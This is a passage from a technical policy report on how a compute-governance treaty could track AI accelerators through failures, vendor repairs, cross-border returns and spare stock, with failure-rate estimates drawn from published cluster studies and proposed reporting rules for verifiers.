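On day 90 the register correctly shows two accelerators, with P3 in the socket and P1 among the spares. A register that tracked only modules could have closed A's entry as scrap and missed B.

Software could check these records automatically. A package with two open parents has been counted twice. If a module is marked as scrapped but its package has neither a new parent nor a record of destruction, the package may be missing. Any new serial number with neither a factory record nor a predecessor needs an explanation. For a module with four packages, the software would keep the entry open until the operator had accounted for all four.

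For working hardware, most of the data is easy to collect. A single query to Nvidia's software can return the board's serial number, the UUID and, on systems that support it, the chassis serial number and slot. Comparing query results from two dates would show which modules had moved, although the operator runs the software and could edit the output. Nvidia's boards also store lifetime memory error counts and total operating time. If a module came back from repair reportedly unchanged but with fewer operating hours than before, the verifier would have reason to ask what the repairer had replaced.

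The link between P1 and board B is harder to obtain because only the repairer sees the package change boards. The operator gets back a working module with a different sticker and can read the chip's number to find that P1 has returned, but cannot tell what happened to a package that did not come back. The repairer would therefore have to file that part of the record, including what happened to every package it removed.

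## Estimating how many accelerators fail each year

If a verifier knew how many accelerators normally fail in a year, it could tell when an operator was reporting too many failures. But published figures range from under 1% a year to more than 17%, mainly because they count different events. The evidence is compatible with the example site's 4% repair rate, and also with 3% or 9%.

### Errors, interruptions, outages and replacements

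Failure figures mix four kinds of event. An error is a fault message that a GPU's driver writes to a log. An interruption occurs when a job stops, often a training run that uses thousands of GPUs. An outage occurs when the operator takes a node (one server in a cluster) out of service for tests or repair. A replacement occurs when a technician swaps one accelerator for another, and it is the only one of the four events that changes a register of individual accelerators.

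Many faults are resolved before that point. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Meta's A100 research clusters, a node that fails a software health check leaves service until staff have fixed it and every check passes. The fix may not involve a new part. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's process. A suspect machine goes offline for many hours of tests and returns to work if it passes. If it fails, diagnostic software identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts are likely to be at fault, a technician acts on the advice, and the tests start again. For a faulty CPU, the technician first takes the part out and plugs it back in, then replaces it if that doesn't help, and finally replaces the motherboard. Wen and colleagues say that reseating a single part may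 be enough to fix many failures.

Google's software is right more than 95% of the time when it flags a part as faulty, so up to one in 20 flagged parts may be healthy. If the same share applied to replacements at the example site, up to 200 working accelerators a year would leave the site labelled as faulty without anyone lying.

Event counts can also be much higher than the number of bad parts. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a node whose GPUs dropped off the system three times in ten months. Outages can overstate the number of bad parts too, because operators often remove more machines than they need to. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stalled job that led the system to remove six machines at once. Several days of stress tests showed that two were defective.

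### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year, the rates per accelerator are:

GPU faults: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6.1%

GPU and memory faults: 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%

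These are interruption rates, and the replacement rate could be higher or lower. A GPU that stopped a job may have worked again after a reset, and one that stopped three jobs counts three times. But the figures leave out accelerators that failed while no job was using them and healthy ones that left the site with a faulty neighbor.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same run to estimate one H100 failure per 50,000 hours, or about 17.5% a year. That estimate includes all 419 interruptions, even those from software bugs and network cables. Counting them all makes sense for planning a training run, where any interruption causes delay, but it would greatly overstate the number of broken accelerators.

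Meta's newer figures are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions they list, 155 came from GPU memory and 50 from faults in the GPU's computing parts. Assuming eight GPUs per server, these two categories together give an annual rate of about 3.2% per accelerator. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the PCIe bus, which connects a server's processors to its other parts. Including all 122 would raise the rate to about 5%, but some of those devices were solid-state drives rather than GPUs.

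The drop from the Llama 3 figures doesn't necessarily mean that fewer accelerators were removed from the racks. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in computing faults partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", and an operator that does this may have fewer interruptions because it removes more hardware. They also traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

Salpekar and colleagues say that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure meant a replacement, the example site, which is the same size, would replace about 29,000 GPUs a year instead of 4,000.

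### What other operators have recorded

Error logs are the least reliable guide to replacements. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, over 855 days. Even after merging identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds of each other, they counted 63,253 errors on 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, or about 32 per GPU a year. A single GPU produced roughly 60% of the errors.

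The same study also gives a figure closer to a replacement rate. Six of the 848 GPUs had double-bit memory errors, which the memory's error-correcting code can detect but not repair, and Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced those GPUs. Six of 848 in 855 days is about 0.3% a year, but the total replacement rate was probably higher because this figure covers only one kind of fault.

Failure rates for one model may not apply to the next. On Delta, GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, but in Meta's 2026 job, memory was the leading cause of interruptions. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

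*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of hosts crashed each month on average over two years, with a worst case of 5%. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this less precisely, as 2–5% of nodes having hardware failures each month. IBM's figure counts whole servers and leaves out GPU faults that did not crash the host. The main cause of crashes was GPU baseboard failure, and in most such cases the vendor had to fix or replace the system.

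The number of register entries these crashes would change depends on how the vendor makes the repair. The example site would have 12,500 eight-GPU servers, so if 2% crashed each month, it would have 3,000 crashes a year. If each crash led to the replacement of one accelerator, 3% of the site's accelerators would be replaced each year. If each led to a new baseboard with eight new modules attached, as in Dell's procedure for the A100, the figure would be 24%. The real figure for IBM is probably well below 24%, because some crashes came from ordinary server memory, which IBM's own staff could replace.

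Some failures need no new hardware. In ByteDance's data on 19 large training jobs, Wan and colleagues found that restarting the job fixed 22.7% of failures, removing machines flagged by automatic checks fixed 32.5%, and undoing recent code changes fixed 9.2%. Kim and colleagues cite a much higher share for restarts, 73%, from a study of 256 GPUs. Excluding failures fixed by a restart would lower the Llama 3 rate of 9.1% to about 7% using the first restart share, or 2.5% using the second. This adjustment is rough because both shares include failures that had nothing to do with GPUs.

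Only one study here directly counts replaced GPUs, and it is very small. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia GPU model from 2018, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper reports an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, calculated by dividing all eight parts by the 128 GPUs. The replacement rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%, but with only one replacement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a little over 4%.

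| Evidence | Event counted | Events per 100 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | Errors | about 3,200 |
| Llama 3 run | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| Llama 3 run | Interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU memory or computing faults | about 3 |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Host crashes | about 3 |
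| Cao and colleagues, second-hand V100s | GPU replacements | 0.8 |

An annual failure rate of 3–4% is a reasonable starting assumption for H100-class hardware, but the evidence is indirect. The larger studies count interruptions or crashes, and the study that counts replacements recorded only one.

### Expected failures at the example site

The expected number of failures is the number of accelerators times the annual failure rate times the fraction of a year. At an annual rate of 4%, the example site would lose 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 1,000 accelerators a quarter. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the total would be within about 60 of 1,000 in roughly 95% of quarters.

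| True annual rate | Expected failures per quarter | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 750 | about 700–800 |
| 4% | 1,000 | about 940–1,060 |
| 9% | 2,250 | about 2,160–2,340 |

If a verifier can't tell whether the true failure rate is 3% or 9%, its estimate of failures could therefore be off by 1,500 accelerators a quarter, compared with about 60 from chance. An operator whose accelerators really fail at 3% could report 9% and divert the difference. Even reporting 4% instead of 3% would hide 250 accelerators a quarter. By the draft treaty's estimate, 250 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about 47 days.

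Uncertainty about the failure rate would be no larger than chance variation only if the verifier knew that the rate was between about 3.75% and 4.25%. None of the published studies is nearly that precise.

Failure counts may also vary more than the simple formula suggests. Wan and colleagues say that failures in large training jobs are typically independent and affect single machines, and they use that assumption to decide how many standby machines to keep. But even if failures are independent from day to day, failure rates can differ between buildings. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares hard disk failures across nine clusters over three years, after allowing for the disk model. The clusters typically differed from their expected totals by about 12%, whereas chance alone would produce less than 3%. Adjusting for the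 age of the disks changed almost nothing. Disks are not accelerators, but with a similar spread at the example site, an honest declaration would typically differ from the expected total by about 120 failures a quarter.

The verifier could narrow the range by asking operators to report all four events separately, with replacements broken down by model, installation date and building. It could then compare sites that run the same hardware. An operator's own history is a weaker check, because an operator that has overstated failures from the start will have a consistent record. Separate counts would also make false reports harder to write, because a genuine failure would usually leave an outage and test results, and the operator would have to invent those too.

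### Whether individual failures are predictable

A verifier would need an exact failure rate less if it could tell which accelerators were likely to fail. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied readings from GPUs in a production cluster and concluded that nobody can accurately predict when a particular GPU will fail, because the readings are too noisy and major failures are too random.

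Ranking nodes by risk, using past failures, was more successful. Once the ranking was in use, the top 5% of nodes accounted for 64% of later failures, compared with 21% under the cluster's previous system. Nodes in that group thus failed at about 34 times the rate of the others. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of predicting when faults will occur. It describes a system called Falcon that aims to warn of faults in particular GPUs before anyone opens a maintenance ticket.

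A risk ranking could help a verifier check failure reports, though this is an inference and nobody has tested it. Based on Ma and colleagues' result, 36% of genuine failures should come from lower-risk nodes, meaning those outside the top 5% by risk. If an operator picked working accelerators at random and reported them as dead, about 95% of those false reports would come from lower-risk nodes. Suppose the example site had 750 real failures in a quarter and added 250 false ones. The share of reports from lower-risk nodes would rise from 36% to about 51%, far more than chance would explain.

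A careful cheater would choose accelerators from the high-risk nodes instead. The operator also holds the data behind the ranking, so it would have to file the ranking before the quarter began. The verifier would also need a way to check that the past failures used in it were real.

### Early failures, age and heat

Hardware is often less reliable when a model first comes out and when a cluster first starts up. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators, early in their product life, that averaged 5.52 disruptions a day during initial deployment. That is over one disruption per accelerator a year, more than ten times the rate from all causes in Meta's 2026 job. Some of these disruptions had no defined error code, so it could be hard to tell whether the hardware was at fault.

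*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), a paper on training a family of AI models, reports that many newly installed clusters behave very differently in the first few weeks after the provider hands them over. On Delta, most of the double-bit memory errors occurred during the testing phase.

Suppose the example site installs 20,000 new accelerators in one month, and they fail at three times the normal rate (an illustrative figure) for their first quarter. They would add 400 failures to the usual 1,000. A verifier that ignored installation dates might mistake the extra failures for diversion, and an operator could use a real delivery to make false failure reports look plausible.

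The count also depends on when a site adds an accelerator to the register. Google, for example, tests new machines before putting them into service. A site that registers accelerators on delivery counts failures in such tests as departures. A site that registers them only after they pass leaves those failures out of its failure rate, and could return defective units to the vendor without listing them.

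There is much less evidence on older accelerators. Cao and colleagues' V100s had typically already spent about three years in a data center, and only one needed replacing in the following year. But the team had stress-tested the GPUs first and rejected unsuitable ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often a whole fleet of that age would fail. Still, it is a reason not to accept a sharp rise in reported failures just because the hardware is a few years old.

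Repeated heating and cooling can damage the connections between a GPU and its board. Cui and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of a GPU "falling off the bus", which means that the server can no longer reach it. Delta recorded 31 such errors in 855 days, though loose connections can also cause them. In Meta's 2026 job, only three of the 678 interruptions came from cooling equipment or the GPUs' thermal parts. None of these figures measures how much faster accelerators fail in a hotter building, so a verifier would have no good basis for adjusting the expected failure rate by temperature.

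Heavy use may also increase faults. Delta's staff linked one common GPU error to demanding machine-learning benchmarks, and the system's A100s were busy only about half the time. A site that trains models around the clock could have more faults than Delta.

### The gap for Blackwell racks

The published rates above come mostly from A100s and H100s, and none is a replacement rate for racks of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. That rate may take time to establish, since Wen and colleagues say it can take more than a year to gather enough repair data on a new platform to train a strong diagnostic model from scratch.

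The older rates could badly underestimate how many GPUs leave these racks, even if each GPU were just as reliable, because replacing a shared board removes its working GPUs too. If each GPU independently had a 4% chance of failing in a year and technicians replaced the whole board each time, nearly 8% of GPUs would leave for repair each year with two GPUs per board, and about 15% with four. At a site with 100,000 GPUs on four-GPU boards, roughly 15,000 would leave each year.

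## Reporting accelerators sent for repair, at home and abroad

When an accelerator leaves for repair, its owner, holder and condition can change on different dates, and a different accelerator often comes back. The register stays correct if whoever lists an accelerator keeps it listed until the next holder confirms receipt. Vendors' return procedures already produce most of the records this would need. But they are designed to settle who pays, so they allow some outcomes a verifier could not accept, such as a customer keeping both the faulty unit and its replacement.

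### The steps of a vendor return

Vendors take back faulty units through a procedure called return-merchandise authorization, or RMA, which begins with diagnosis. Nvidia's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide for its older Tesla data-center boards, asks customers to send system logs and the results of a program that tests the GPU's arithmetic and memory. If the GPU passes or can't run the program, the customer has to check the power cables, reseat the board and test whether the fault recurs when the board is in another machine.

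The customer then needs authorization. At Nvidia, a support engineer first confirms that the contract covers the unit and that troubleshooting shows it needs to be returned. For GPUs covered by Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), Nvidia helps find the fault, but the customer has to get the replacement through the server's maker, which adds another company to the chain. Supermicro asks for the serial number, model, invoice details and reason before it issues an RMA number, which lapses if the product doesn't arrive within 30 days. Its standard warranty excludes other companies' components, so an Nvidia module may come under separate terms. If a register marked a unit as gone when its return was authorized, the entry would be wrong whenever the RMA number lapsed.

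Next, a technician removes the module and a carrier takes it to the repairer, who tests it. Some returned units turn out to be healthy, and the *General Warranty* of MiTAC, another server maker, classes them as "no trouble found". The repairer should report this result promptly, because the register would otherwise list a working accelerator as broken. After the test, the repairer fixes, exchanges or scraps the unit, or refunds the customer.

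The status codes below are a proposal. The ownership column simplifies contracts that differ between vendors.

| Status code | Owner | Holder | What the inventory-change report should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under diagnosis | Operator | Operator | No report yet; the operator keeps the logs |
| Return authorized | Operator | Operator | RMA number and reason, filed with the removal report |
| Removed, awaiting shipment | Operator | Operator | Date, package and module numbers, last attestation, number of any replacement |
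| In transit for repair | Usually the operator | Carrier | Carrier, destination, date due back |
| At repairer | Operator for a repair; usually the vendor for an exchange | Repairer | Repairer's confirmation of receipt, then the test result |
| Returned | Operator | Operator | Date, work done, any changed numbers |
| Exchanged | Vendor | Vendor | Link to the replacement; the vendor's entry opens as the operator's closes |
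| Unusable, awaiting destruction | Operator or vendor, depending on the contract | Repairer | Test result and storage location |

The operator would file the reports up to shipment, and the repairer would report the accelerator's arrival and test result. Diagnosis needs no report because many faults disappear after a reset.

US export rules already require a shorter version of such a report for some goods. Under *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, from the US export control agency BIS, exporters who repair or replace certain military items and security scanners must record the item, the type of repair, its location, the recipient, the quantity and the destination country. They also need certification that the replaced item was destroyed or returned. These record rules do not cover AI chips. A version for accelerators would also need serial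 numbers and dates.

### Repair, exchange and early replacement

A vendor may repair a module and return it to the operator, or keep it and send another one, often refurbished, in exchange. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which covers its own DGX servers, allows either and lets Nvidia use new or refurbished parts. The operator may therefore not know, when it ships a module, whether that module will return, so the first report should leave the outcome open.

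MiTAC can ship a replacement after receiving the faulty part, ship one beforehand, or repair the part and send it back. For servers with GPUs in the OAM format, a kind of plug-in accelerator module, it repairs and returns the hardware, and customers send the "GPU nodes" directly to service centers in the United States or Taiwan.

When the replacement comes first, the operator briefly has two modules for one slot. Vendors limit how long this can last:

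| Vendor | Deadline for the faulty unit | If the customer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, DGX servers | With the carrier within 10 days of the replacement's delivery | Customer has bought the replacement |
| MiTAC | Returned within 10 business days of receiving the replacement | MiTAC charges its full cost |
| Supermicro | Received within 30 days of the replacement's shipment | Customer owes its value |
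| HPE | Set by HPE, at most 30 days after the replacement's shipment | HPE bills full list price |

Local rules can be stricter. HPE's *United Kingdom & Channel Islands UPS*, a page of return instructions, gives customers three working days.

If the example site kept each faulty module for eight days after its replacement arrived, then with about 11 failures a day it would hold roughly 89 more modules than it has slots. Under the draft treaty, broken chips still count as functional, so a site already at its permitted capacity would exceed the limit through ordinary repairs. A treaty with site limits would need to allow for this overlap.

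Ownership usually passes to the vendor in an exchange. HPE states that the replaced product becomes its property. Dell sells a service called Keep Your GPU, but a customer who buys it and still sends in the old GPU transfers ownership to Dell. The register should record ownership but base the duty to report on custody, because an inspector can check who has a module more easily than who owns it.

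### How a unit gets counted twice or by nobody

Suppose module X fails on day 0. Its replacement, module Y, arrives on day 2, and the operator ships X on day 10. The vendor receives X on day 15, repairs it, and on day 60 delivers it to a second operator as a refurbished replacement.

If the first operator deletes X from its list when shipping it and the vendor files nothing, X is unlisted for 50 days. With 1,000 such exchanges a quarter, about 556 accelerators would be unlisted at any time. If the first operator instead keeps X listed as "under repair" because it expects X back, X appears twice once the second operator registers it. A shared register could flag the duplicate serial number automatically, but two states with separate registers might never notice it.

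The vendor can prevent both errors by reporting X's arrival on day 15. That report closes the first operator's entry and opens the vendor's, which stays open until the second operator confirms delivery. This rule would require repairers and vendors to report, although most treaty proposals concentrate on data centers. It would also add work for smaller companies. MiTAC, for example, leaves warranty service for indirect customers to the distributors that sold them the equipment.

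Repair depots may need monitoring too. Scher and colleagues would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. A busy depot would quickly exceed that limit, but a small one might not. Nvidia has more than 50 service centers, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. If 500 modules were spread evenly over 50 centers, each would have only 10, though other customers' modules would add to that. A treaty could cover small depots by requiring every authorized repairer to report.

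### How many units are away at once

The average number of units away equals the number sent each day times the average number of days they stay away. The example site sends about 1,000 a quarter. If each is away for 45 days, the calculation is:

1,000 ÷ 90 × 45 = 500

The 45 days are an assumption. MiTAC aims to repair parts within 15 business days, or about 21 calendar days, but this target excludes shipping and is only a "best effort".

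| Average time away | Units away at any time |
|---|---|
| 21 days | about 233 |
| 45 days | 500 |
| 90 days | 1,000 |

These figures include exchanged units until the vendor closes the case by adding them to its own stock or scrapping them. If every return were an exchange, the first operator's part of the pipeline would end when the vendor received the module, and the rest would belong on the vendor's list.

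Five hundred H100s is 31 times the draft treaty's threshold. If they were all working and in one hidden cluster, they could reach the treaty's training limit in about 23 days.

The total is also a useful check, because chance alone should rarely move it outside the range of about 455 to 545. A rise to 600 with no rise in returns would mean that repairs now take 54 days on average, or that about 100 units have stopped coming back. The repairers' receipts would show which. The check works less well when a vendor runs out of parts, which delays many repairs at once.

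### Which state lists a unit sent abroad

Three arrangements are possible when a module crosses a border for repair.

**The sending state keeps the accelerator on its register.** This gives the right national total if the same module returns. But inspectors in the repairing state would find accelerators that aren't on that state's list, and inspectors in the sending state could not see the accelerators on its list that are away for repair.

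**The repairing state lists it instead.** This reflects where the hardware is and suits an exchange, since the old module is not going back. But for ordinary repairs, it makes a country with large depots appear to own computing capacity that belongs to others. The module also goes unlisted during shipping unless the sending state waits for confirmation before closing its entry.

**Both states list the module.** The sending state marks it "temporarily abroad" and counts it in its national total. The repairing state lists it as a visiting unit but doesn't count it. Both entries carry the same serial number and return date. This option needs the most coordination, but inspectors in either country can account for the module, and adding the two national totals doesn't count it twice. If both states counted the site's 500 modules, the combined total would be 500 too high.

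The third arrangement is best for repairs. If the repair turns into an exchange, the sending state should stop counting the old module, and the vendor's state should start counting it, on the date the vendor reports the change. The replacement needs its own entry. These records would matter most during shipping and warehousing, when checking a chip's location by its response time reveals little, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

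### Existing customs and export rules

Customs law already treats goods sent for repair separately, mainly to decide how much duty to charge. The United States can admit goods for repair duty-free under a bond, normally for up to a year, if the importer then exports or destroys them. The EU's standard exchange procedure lets a company import an equivalent item to replace a defective one it sends abroad, even before the defective item leaves. The US rule is a working model for a return deadline, and the EU procedure is one for linking a defective unit to its replacement, though neither exists to limit computing power.

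US export controls depend more directly on what the hardware can do. BIS's *Part 740* sets out the conditions under which companies can export controlled goods without applying for a license. Two of these license exceptions concern repairs.

The temporary-export exception covers goods sent abroad for inspection, testing or repair. They must come back as soon as practicable and within a year. An owner who needs longer has to apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and BIS can extend the stay to four years in total. The exception is unavailable if the exporter already knows the unit will stay abroad longer than these terms allow. It therefore covers the repair of a US operator's own module, but not a planned exchange in which a foreign vendor keeps the module.

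The servicing and replacement exception lets a repairer send back a foreign customer's unit or send a replacement for a defective one. The repair or replacement must not improve the equipment's performance, so a vendor that had run out of H100s could not use the exception to send a faster model. The old unit must be destroyed or promptly returned. Exporters can't use the exception to build up spares abroad, but they can refill an authorized stock as the customer uses it.

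The rules are looser for parts than for whole equipment. A company can replace a worn part but not equipment that has worn out from normal use. BIS counts circuit boards with mounted components as parts but excludes major subsystems made up of several such assemblies, so a single module would probably qualify as a part, but a baseboard carrying eight might not.

Both exceptions cover advanced AI chips. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, the online text as of July 9, 2026, bars the use of many exceptions for sending these chips to countries such as China but still allows the repair and replacement exceptions. Those two exceptions don't cover sales to countries the US designates as supporting terrorism. The original export must also have been lawful, and the original license may require a new license for any replacement.

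BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that foreign branches of companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries need licenses for advanced chips unless a listed exception applies. It added that "bona fide operators" of data centers need not stop servicing or disposing of their hardware because of the guidance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define that term.

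If no license exception applies, the place of repair can affect how BIS reviews an application to return a chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) explains that shipments from other countries still face the presumption of denial. A module repaired in the United States could therefore be easier to return to a Chinese owner than one repaired in Taiwan.

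### Late, partial and missing returns

One year is too long a deadline for a register meant to detect hidden training runs. By the draft treaty's estimate, a run at its limit takes 32 accelerator-years. An operator could falsely report working H100s as away for repair, use them in a hidden cluster and return every one on time:

| Time allowed away | H100s needed to finish the run |
|---|---|
| 90 days | about 130 |
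| One year | 32 |
| Four years | 8 |

A 90-day deadline would be twice the assumed average repair time. If 5% of genuine repairs missed the deadline, the example site would have to explain 50 late returns a quarter, which seems manageable. Both the operator and the repairer should confirm any extension.

An operator could get around the deadline by rotating the units. Keeping 40 working accelerators away at all times, each for 90 days, would take about 160 false reports a year. The verifier therefore also needs to limit the total number of units away and confirm with repairers that each unit arrived.

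Partial returns are easy to miss when several accelerators travel together. The server company Exxact sometimes takes back a whole system when a fault involves several components or is unsafe to repair on site. Suppose an operator sends back a server with eight accelerators, one of them faulty, and receives it with seven originals and one replacement. If the operator then closes the whole shipment, the faulty original disappears from the register. The operator should instead list all eight accelerators in the report and close each entry separately. If 50 of the site's 1,000 quarterly failures led to whole-server returns of this kind, 350 working accelerators would travel with the faulty ones.

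Some units never come back because the vendor exchanges, scraps or refunds them. Exxact's *RMA Workflow* recommends closing a case only after it is clear what happened to the unit. A register should likewise keep its entry open until then, even after a refund, because settling the customer's claim doesn't establish where the accelerator is.

The customer may also keep the faulty unit. Dell offers a service for this, and Nvidia sells media retention services to customers who can't give up certain parts because they may contain sensitive data. Nvidia can also waive the duty to return a unit. In each case the operator should change the old accelerator's status to "retained after exchange" and keep it on the register until someone certifies its destruction. Without that status, an operator could report a working module as faulty, pay for the replacement and keep both. The vendor would have little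 reason to object because it would lose no money.

The sender should report any unit lost in transit, since the sender already bears that risk under MiTAC's terms. The entry should stay open as "missing" while the verifier checks the carrier's records.

### Advance notice and standing permission

The draft treaty's 14 days' notice would let inspectors examine a module before it leaves, rather than having to find it afterwards at a depot, perhaps in another country. But the wait conflicts with ordinary repair contracts. Nvidia ships standard DGX replacements by the next business day after approval and gives the customer 10 days to hand over the old part. If the customer must give 14 days' notice before shipping it, they will miss that deadline unless Nvidia grants an extension. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the example site would owe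 about $125 million a year if it were charged for all 4,000 of its annual replacements.

The rule could also delay the incoming replacement. Nvidia sells a service that replaces faulty hardware within four hours, which would be pointless if the replacement needed two weeks' notice. With that delay, about 150 slots at the example site would be empty at any time. That is 0.15% of the site's accelerators, but if each empty slot put a different eight-GPU server out of use, the loss would be about 1.2%. Spares already on site would prevent most of this loss.

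Standing permission would solve this better than an emergency exemption. The verifier would approve a repair route once, instead of approving each module. US license exceptions work in a similar way: exporters certify that they meet the conditions by using the exception, and BIS can suspend it without notice. For accelerators, the permission could have these terms:

- The operator uses only named repairers that report to the register.
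- It reports each removal within 24 hours and before shipment, with the package and module numbers.
- The repairer confirms receipt within 10 days of shipment, and every unit has a 90-day deadline.
- No more than 600 units are away at once, which leaves room above the expected 500 for chance and slow repairs.
- The verifier can hold a random 5% of outgoing modules for up to two days to examine them.

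The random holds would replace some of the protection that advance notice provides. At the example site, they would require 200 examinations a year, about four a week. If an operator falsely reported 40 working accelerators as faulty, the chance of selecting at least one of them would be about 87%. The examination would still have to be thorough enough to catch the operator, because a dead module with a false label could pass a quick check. The operator must also not know which modules the verifier will choose until it has filed the removal report.

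The verifier could suspend the permission if too many units became overdue or a repairer stopped confirming receipts. The operator would then have to give 14 days' notice for each return, which would be burdensome enough to encourage accurate reporting. Planned transfers of working accelerators would always need the full 14 days' notice.

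## Counting spare and powered-down accelerators

An operator can replace a failed module the same day only if a working spare is close by. Large sites therefore keep spare accelerators that sit idle most of the time, and estimates of how many they need range from under 1% to 20% of the number in use. The register should list every spare, whether powered on or off, because a working accelerator on a shelf is easier to remove unnoticed than one in a running server.

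### Four kinds of spare

Hot spares are switched on inside the running cluster. Many large training jobs stop when one GPU fails, leaving thousands of others idle until a replacement is found. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that handing back a job's GPUs and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes, and that keeping a few in reserve cut the delay sharply. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's spare machines load the job's software in advance and wait for a signal to join.

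Cold standby accelerators are working units that the operator keeps powered down as replacements. Installing one takes longer than activating a hot spare, but it uses no electricity until then and can fill a slot for the weeks that a repair lasts.

A vendor may also store spare parts at a customer's site to meet a short deadline, such as the four hours in Nvidia's replacement service. The contract determines whether the customer owns these parts before a technician installs them.

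The last kind is accelerators awaiting diagnosis, many of which work. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance removes whole groups of eight machines to isolate a fault quickly, although Wan and colleagues say that usually only one or two are faulty. Each machine holds eight GPUs, so a removal usually takes at least 48 GPUs in healthy machines out of service, three times the draft treaty's threshold. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes similar decisions on a cluster of 63 servers with Nvidia B200s. Operators excluded servers because of confirmed faults, slow performance or caution, and three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

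In a cloud, the provider usually owns the spares, even those a customer has reserved. Google Cloud, for example, moves customers' work from underperforming machines to healthy ones in a spare pool. The provider should list these spares because it has custody of them, and a second entry from the customer would count them twice.

The numbers below are illustrative and come on top of 100,000 accelerators in use at the example site.

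| Kind | Owner | Switched on? | Number | In an "operating" total? | In an "installed" total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spare | Operator or cloud provider | Yes | 4,000 | Not if only busy accelerators count | Yes |
| Cold standby on a shelf | Operator | No | 1,000 | No | No |
| Vendor stock on site | Depends on the contract | No | 500 | No | No |
| Awaiting diagnosis | Operator or cloud provider | Sometimes | 1,500 | No | Yes, until removed from the rack |

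### How many spares a site needs

The highest estimate comes from the Delta supercomputer study. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 20% more GPUs if recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, or 5% more if recovery took five minutes. At the example site, those percentages would mean 5,000 to 20,000 extra accelerators.

These figures are projections, and they probably overstate how many replacement modules a site needs. The simulation assumed a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. Even if that applies to each GPU separately and each recovery takes 40 minutes, only about five of the 800 GPUs would be down at any moment, or about 21 if each failure took down a four-GPU server. Most of the 160 extra GPUs therefore seem to make up for lost computing time rather than replace failed modules. The assumed failure rate also comes from error logs,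 which are a poor guide to how many GPUs are replaced.

Counts from real clusters are lower. *SIGMA* reports that Microsoft's cluster of 2,144 accelerators had 3.37% reserved for backups. It puts the total unused share at about 5%, mainly because users reserved extra capacity in case disruptions suddenly increased. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 used in training.

Rack-scale systems can need more spares because their GPUs depend on each other more closely. A training job may split each layer of a model across most of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72, so one failure can make the whole group unusable for that job. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) estimates that with groups of 64, a cluster's usable capacity falls to 94% when 0.1% of its GPUs are unavailable. In the paper's simulation, a job on 32,000 GPUs would need about 2,500 spares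 to keep running at full size.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Reserve Flexible Training Plans for ML workloads* recommends keeping one of a rack's 18 servers, or four of its 72 GPUs, as a spare. Going without a spare may slow recovery and limit the support AWS can give. Customers pay for the whole rack whether or not they keep one.

| Evidence | Spares | Share of accelerators in use | For 100,000 in use |
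|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, ByteDance | 4 machines for 1,024 | 0.4% | about 390 |
| *SIGMA* | 3.37% of the cluster | 3.6% | about 3,600 |
| Lablup | 3 servers for 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| AWS recommendation | 1 server for 17 | 5.9% | about 5,900 |
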